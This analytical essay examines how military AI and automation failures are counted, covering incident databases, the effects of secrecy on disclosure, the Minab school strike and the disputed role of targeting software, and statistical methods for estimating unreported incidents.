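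A study of migrant deaths at sea may be the best guide to estimating unreported automation failures. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) started with 1,562 recorded deadly incidents. They treated reports from international organizations, governments, charities and the media as four lists. Their model allows the lists to depend on each other and the chance of being reported to vary with the number of deaths and over time. They estimate that there were between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents in all, and that the smaller ones were more likely to go unreported.

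In this study, one team collected all the reports and may not have noted every source for an incident it already knew about, a weakness that would matter for military incidents too. Missing sources would make the lists seem to overlap less than they did, which tends to raise the estimate. The study also covers only incidents with at least one death, whereas most automation failures probably hurt nobody. It had more than 1,500 incidents, and we could learn almost nothing by fitting such a flexible model to the 11 in the table of disclosure lags.

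Even with more data, the full number of failures may be impossible to estimate reliably. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) show in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* that this is generally true when cases differ in their chance of being listed, especially if many have a chance close to zero. They propose estimating only the number of cases whose chance is above some threshold. For military automation, that might mean failures with at least a 1 percent chance of appearing on a public list. This estimate would leave out false tracks that operators dismiss and never record, which may well be the most common kind of failure.

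## Counting military AI incidents

Anyone counting failures of military AI, as opposed to automation in general, will probably start with two public databases. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both rely heavily on news reports, so they leave out most of the military incidents that journalists miss.

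### How the entries get there

Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database with articles. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or about 40 each. Most contributors happen to read about an incident and send in the article, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search in other languages. Human editors then decide whether the article describes an AI incident. Their definition is broad, since an "alleged" harm or near harm is enough if it implicates an AI system.

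The OECD monitor instead gets clusters of articles about the same event from a news service and uses language models to sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, even indirectly. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The monitor processes news in a moving four-day window, so it may treat articles about the same event as separate incidents if they were published more than four days apart. This is especially likely with military failures, because official findings often come out long after the first reports. For example, the monitor could count the two rounds of coverage of the USS Gettysburg shootdown as two incidents.

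The language models also let through articles that are not about any particular event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The number of military entries may not fall nearly as much, but the monitor's total still isn't a reliable count of separate events.

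In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the two databases with a third, AIAAIC. They checked whether each OECD entry involved actual harm and combined records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed a few months earlier.

Filtering by label is not enough to find the military entries. The OECD monitor has a heading for "Government, security, and defence", which would cover a mistaken arrest by police as well as a stray missile. MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the national-security impact of every entry in the AI Incident Database, but a fake video of a president might rate highly without involving any armed force, and the crash of an Army drone might rate low. A reliable military total would require people to read the entries and agree on which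 ones count.

Some military items in the AI Incident Database do not describe a failure. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), whose text is in the database, reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, within hours of President Trump's order to stop using the company's products. The article describes a use of AI and a political quarrel, but no error. The database also includes a news article on one of the most retold automation failures, the Patriot shootdown of a Navy jet in 2003, although few people at the time would have called Patriot AI.

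### When a failed test is an incident

The US Navy has been testing uncrewed, self-steering boats made by Saronic and BlackSea. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* attributes two accidents to software glitches: a collision between two of the boats, and the capsizing of a support boat, which threw its captain into the water. The OECD's monitor labels this an incident because the collision damaged property. If the same glitch had caused a near miss instead, the monitor would have labeled the event a hazard, even though the software would have been just as faulty.

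A second entry covers Anduril, an American company that makes drones and other autonomous weapons. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* lists 35 articles from late November and early December 2025. The monitor labels 27 of the articles as incidents, seven as hazards and one as background information.

The monitor sometimes gives different labels to copies of the same story. Yahoo Finance and U.S. News & World Report carried the same story about crashes of Anduril drones, under the same headline. The monitor labels the first copy a hazard, because "no direct harm has occurred", and the second an incident, because the crashes destroyed property. Two Taiwanese outlets that shared a headline about the crashes also got different labels. The monitor's software apparently applies no fixed rule on whether a wrecked drone counts as harm. An event with 35 articles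 will still probably get the majority label, but if the monitor had found only one of them, chosen at random, the chance of "hazard" would have been one in five.

The Anduril entry also counts several failures as one incident. Its articles describe two test crashes of the Altius drone, boats that stopped responding to commands, an anti-drone system that started a fire, and drones that Ukrainian troops stopped using because of poor performance under jamming. The boats may overlap with the Navy boats in the other entry, since both entries involve trials of uncrewed boats and neither summary gives dates.

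The OECD monitor's basis for assigning causes is even weaker. It classifies the drones as AI systems because they fly themselves, then classifies their crashes as AI malfunctions. But a drone that flies itself can crash for the same reasons as any other aircraft, such as the damaged wire that brought down a Reaper in 2025. Safety centers obscure software faults by recording them under broad categories such as maintenance, and the monitor may have the opposite problem of attributing every broken part to AI.

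Anduril responded that failures are part of development, which is a fair point. Engineers run tests to make things fail, so a database that counts each failed test as an incident will make the most thorough company look the most dangerous. But leaving the tests out would be worse. Patriot's tests revealed its trouble with friendly aircraft years before it killed anyone. A better database would list test failures separately and record the number of tests.

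### What secrecy does at each of six filters

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident has to pass six filters before it appears in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, and make a record that survives. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must capture the report, and the incident must fall within the database's scope. Most of their examples are civilian. Secrecy makes all six filters harder to pass, in different ways.

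*Detection.* Armed forces often see the results of a strike only from above, and outsiders may not be able to reach the site. The US military has a standard series of reviews to find out what a strike hit, but commanders do not always complete it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterward, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides.

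Incidents are hard to attribute to AI because outsiders usually don't know which software a unit was using. Central Command declined to comment when The Wall Street Journal asked about specific systems in the Iran war. Insiders can be unaware too, as the recipients of the false intelligence report on a Chinese ship may have been.

Incidents may go unrecorded because units keep no logs, as with American Patriot batteries in 1991 and 2003. Classification also divides records among systems with different users. One office may know what the computer recommended while another knows what the missile hit, and neither may realize that together they have evidence of a failure.

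Organizations rarely report their own AI failures, even when they have legal duties to the public. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that must tell American investors about material risks, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent. Armed forces have no investors to inform and can classify the evidence.

The OECD monitor relies on news reports, so it would probably miss a failure made public only in a declassified memo. The AI Incident Database accepts legal filings and academic papers, but one of its volunteers has to find them. A Russian or Chinese failure described in a specialist journal would enter the database only if a volunteer read such journals.

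Editors have to decide whether a system uses AI, but governments often keep secret what a weapon automates, as with the A-135 missile-defense system. An editor who cannot tell whether the software learned from data or followed fixed rules may reasonably leave the case out.

A failure must pass all six filters to reach the database, so its chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a civilian failure has an 80 percent chance at each filter. Its chance of reaching the database is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. A military failure with a 60 percent chance at each filter has a 4.7 percent chance overall, less than a fifth as high, although no single filter is much stricter. If the military failure instead has an 80 percent chance at five filters and a 1 percent chance of disclosure, the result is 0.3 percent. Because the chances multiply, removing one obstacle may add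 few entries. A government could declassify every record of its AI failures and still reveal little if nobody had attributed the failures to AI.

Reporting laws do little to help count military AI incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The reports it does require don't have to be made public. California's law applies only to a few developers of the most advanced models, and they have to report only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. A similar law in New York takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

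American safety centers don't separate AI from other causes in their regular public figures. The Pentagon may keep an internal count of AI incidents, but the senators who asked in September 2026 about undisclosed targeting failures apparently did not have one.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead. Earlier reports gave higher figures, such as the 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

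The evidence that American forces hit the school is strong. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said a military investigation had reached this conclusion in its preliminary findings. The UN mission also blamed an American strike. But the Associated Press (2026) reported that after more than 120 days the US administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the military's findings. It still had not released them in late November.

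The site's history is part of the explanation. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own website.

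An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019. According to Los Angeles Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst flagged it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but none updated the database, which still listed it as a military site. Planners relied on images that were seven years old.

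The database dates from the 1980s and depends on people to enter information by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO had already criticized the system's shortcomings in 2020. Old target data had also been a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some of it was 10 or 20 years old.

CNN's sources describe a different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target development software contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck it. Both accounts may be true, but they suggest different remedies. Linking the databases would have shown planners the analyst's note, but would not have helped with officials who had already decided to skip the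 checks.

It is also unclear how much checking the military did. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts confirm the underlying intelligence. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a war, but it is not publicly known whether Central Command requested it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week. Months later, its leaders had not ordered the third, an intelligence review meant to help explain what had happened.

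### What part AI played

American forces chose many of their targets in Iran with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school, Air Force Times reported.

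The fullest answer so far comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes it. Military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this lapse to staff cuts and changes to their role.

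Other sources deny that AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points to the outdated information. Reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Preliminary military findings and a UN mission | Well supported |
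| Target records were out of date | Sources in several news investigations | Well supported, but the Pentagon's findings are unpublished |
| Maven helped choose targets in the war | Senior officials | Well supported |
| Maven recommended this site | Bloomberg's sources | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | Bloomberg's sources | Disputed |
| Software ordered the strike on its own | None | Unsupported |

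The role of Claude, which worked alongside Maven, is harder to establish. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while O'Connor writes that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The number of targets struck may have been retold as the number Claude suggested, or the two figures may be similar by coincidence. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. None of these claims connects Claude to the school.

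Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg reported nothing that contradicts him, but this does not settle whether automation contributed. A person also decided to fire on Iran Air flight 655. Minab qualifies as an automation failure under the wide definition if Bloomberg's sources are right, but if Maven only displayed an entry that planners would have selected anyway, Minab is better described as a failure to maintain a database.

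The two AI databases have lower standards for inclusion. The OECD's definition includes any use of an AI system that leads to harm, even indirectly, so Maven need not have malfunctioned. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm. Minab could therefore enter both lists on the existing evidence, and it might stay there even if Maven were later found to have made no difference.

To resolve the dispute, investigators would need to know what would have happened without Maven. The old label would still have been in the target database, and human planners working from it might have chosen the same building, though they would have chosen far fewer targets in a day. According to Bloomberg, Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Lewis told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often cause civilian harm, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed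 up this kind of error.

Suppose that 1 in 2,000 entries in a target database is a civilian site with an outdated label, and that nobody catches these errors. A campaign that strikes 500 targets would hit 0.25 such sites on average, while one that strikes 13,000 would hit 6.5. If AI software made the larger campaign possible, the expected number of mistakes would be 26 times as high, even though each target would be no more likely to be wrong. Someone who blames the database and someone who blames the AI could both accept this calculation and still disagree about whether speeding up the strikes is enough to make the AI a cause.

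Investigators could use Maven's logs to answer narrower questions, such as how highly it ranked the site, whether anyone saw a warning about the age of the data, and how long reviewers spent on the site. Until they publish such evidence, a careful list should include Minab as a mistaken strike in which AI was reportedly involved but its causal role is disputed. The case is already becoming famous, and O'Connor compares its death toll with that of the Vincennes shootdown.

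### Why the totals can rise

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things. If *E* is exposure, *f* is the number of failures per use and *r* is the chance that a failure ends up in the database, the expected count is:

*N* = *E* × *f* × *r*

Here is an invented armed force in two years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures per use | 1% | 0.5% |
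| Chance of being recorded | 20% | 40% |
| Actual failures | 10 | 50 |
| Recorded incidents | 2 | 20 |

Recorded incidents rise tenfold, even though each use has become half as risky. Greater use still raises actual failures fivefold, and better recording doubles the share that is recorded. A reader who saw only the last row could not tell which of these changes had happened.

Military use of AI has clearly grown. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, and O'Connor reports 13,000 targets struck in the first month of the Iran war. News coverage has probably grown too, because a deadly case such as Minab encourages journalists to look for others. Either change would add entries even if the software failed at the same rate as before.

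Mengesha and colleagues found a civilian example of this in chatbots and self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of cases within those entries rose from two to at least 10,014, because a few of the new entries summarized large numbers of conversations. Instead of using the database totals, the researchers then made their own estimates from figures on chatbot use and on how often the models responded badly. By those estimates, harmful conversations in the United States rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harm per conversation fell by almost half.

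That estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, which had the best data. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, their model gave a 59 percent chance that use was rising while harm per use fell. It also gave a 32 percent chance that the data could not support any classification, and few military questions have data nearly this good.

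### A question about targets in Iran

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. A military version might be, "Of the sites in Iran that American forces struck each month on Maven's recommendation, how many were civilian sites with an outdated military label?"

This wording excludes correct labels with bad coordinates and mistakes that someone caught before the strike. It also requires evidence that Maven recommended each site. With a broader question about "AI targeting errors", researchers could count different things and then argue about the totals.

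The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement from an authoritative source | A complete official log of strikes |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Strike totals and an estimated share that Maven recommended |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Former targeting officers' estimate of the error rate |
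| 4 | Abstain | No defensible range |

Researchers have to abstain when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or when the experts cannot agree.

Exposure might reach the second tier. O'Connor's figure of 13,000 targets in a month apparently covers the joint campaign, so it may include Israeli strikes. The share that Maven recommended is also unknown. If Maven recommended between a tenth and all of the targets, exposure was between 1,300 and 13,000 sites, a range of one order of magnitude.

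The estimate of harm is much worse. Minab could provide a minimum of one mistaken strike, but only if Maven recommended the school. Otherwise the minimum is zero, which the model cannot use because it requires a positive number. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the minimum is one, and a maximum above 100 would make the range exceed two orders of magnitude. One hundred such mistakes would be 1 in 130 of the 13,000 targets, so former targeting officers could use the third tier only if they had good reason to rule out a higher error rate.

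Researchers probably cannot rule out other mistaken strikes. The target database contained old labels, at least two intelligence databases were not connected to it, and officials reportedly ignored warnings to recheck the data. An error rate of 2 percent, used here only as an illustration, would mean 260 mistaken sites, though the real number may be far lower. A missile that destroyed an empty warehouse with an outdated label would probably have attracted little attention, so the lack of news reports does not show that no such strikes occurred. The method therefore requires researchers to abstain from estimating the error rate. By contrast, reports of the number killed at the school, from 156 to 175, differ by only about 12 percent.

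Comparing two months would not make the estimate reliable. Mengesha and colleagues point out that trends can be more reliable than totals, because a stable bias cancels out. If journalists discover a tenth of all mistakes in both March and April, the number they discover will double if mistakes double. But this requires several known cases in each month and a steady rate of discovery. The war has one well-known candidate, and its notoriety has probably changed how hard journalists look. Exposure may have fallen, since by July the head of Central Command had reportedly said that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Without an estimate of harm, however, a fall in exposure does not show whether targeting was becoming safer or more dangerous per strike.

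Abstention can favor secretive militaries, because the organization that might be at fault also controls the evidence. A military that publishes some of its errors may be classified as "escalating", while a more secretive one remains "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues regard an unclassifiable result as a finding that can justify better monitoring. For armed forces, it would be sensible to publish the reason beside the result, so that readers can tell whether incidents are rare or records are being withheld.

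A modest audit could answer the Iran question. Suppose an inspector general chose 390 of the 13,000 strikes at random, compared each site with current images and other intelligence, and found no civilian site with an outdated military label. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate would be below about 1 in 130, or at most about 100 such mistakes in the whole campaign. This limit would also apply to the mistakes involving Maven, because they are a subset, so the auditors would not need to determine what caused the strike on the school.
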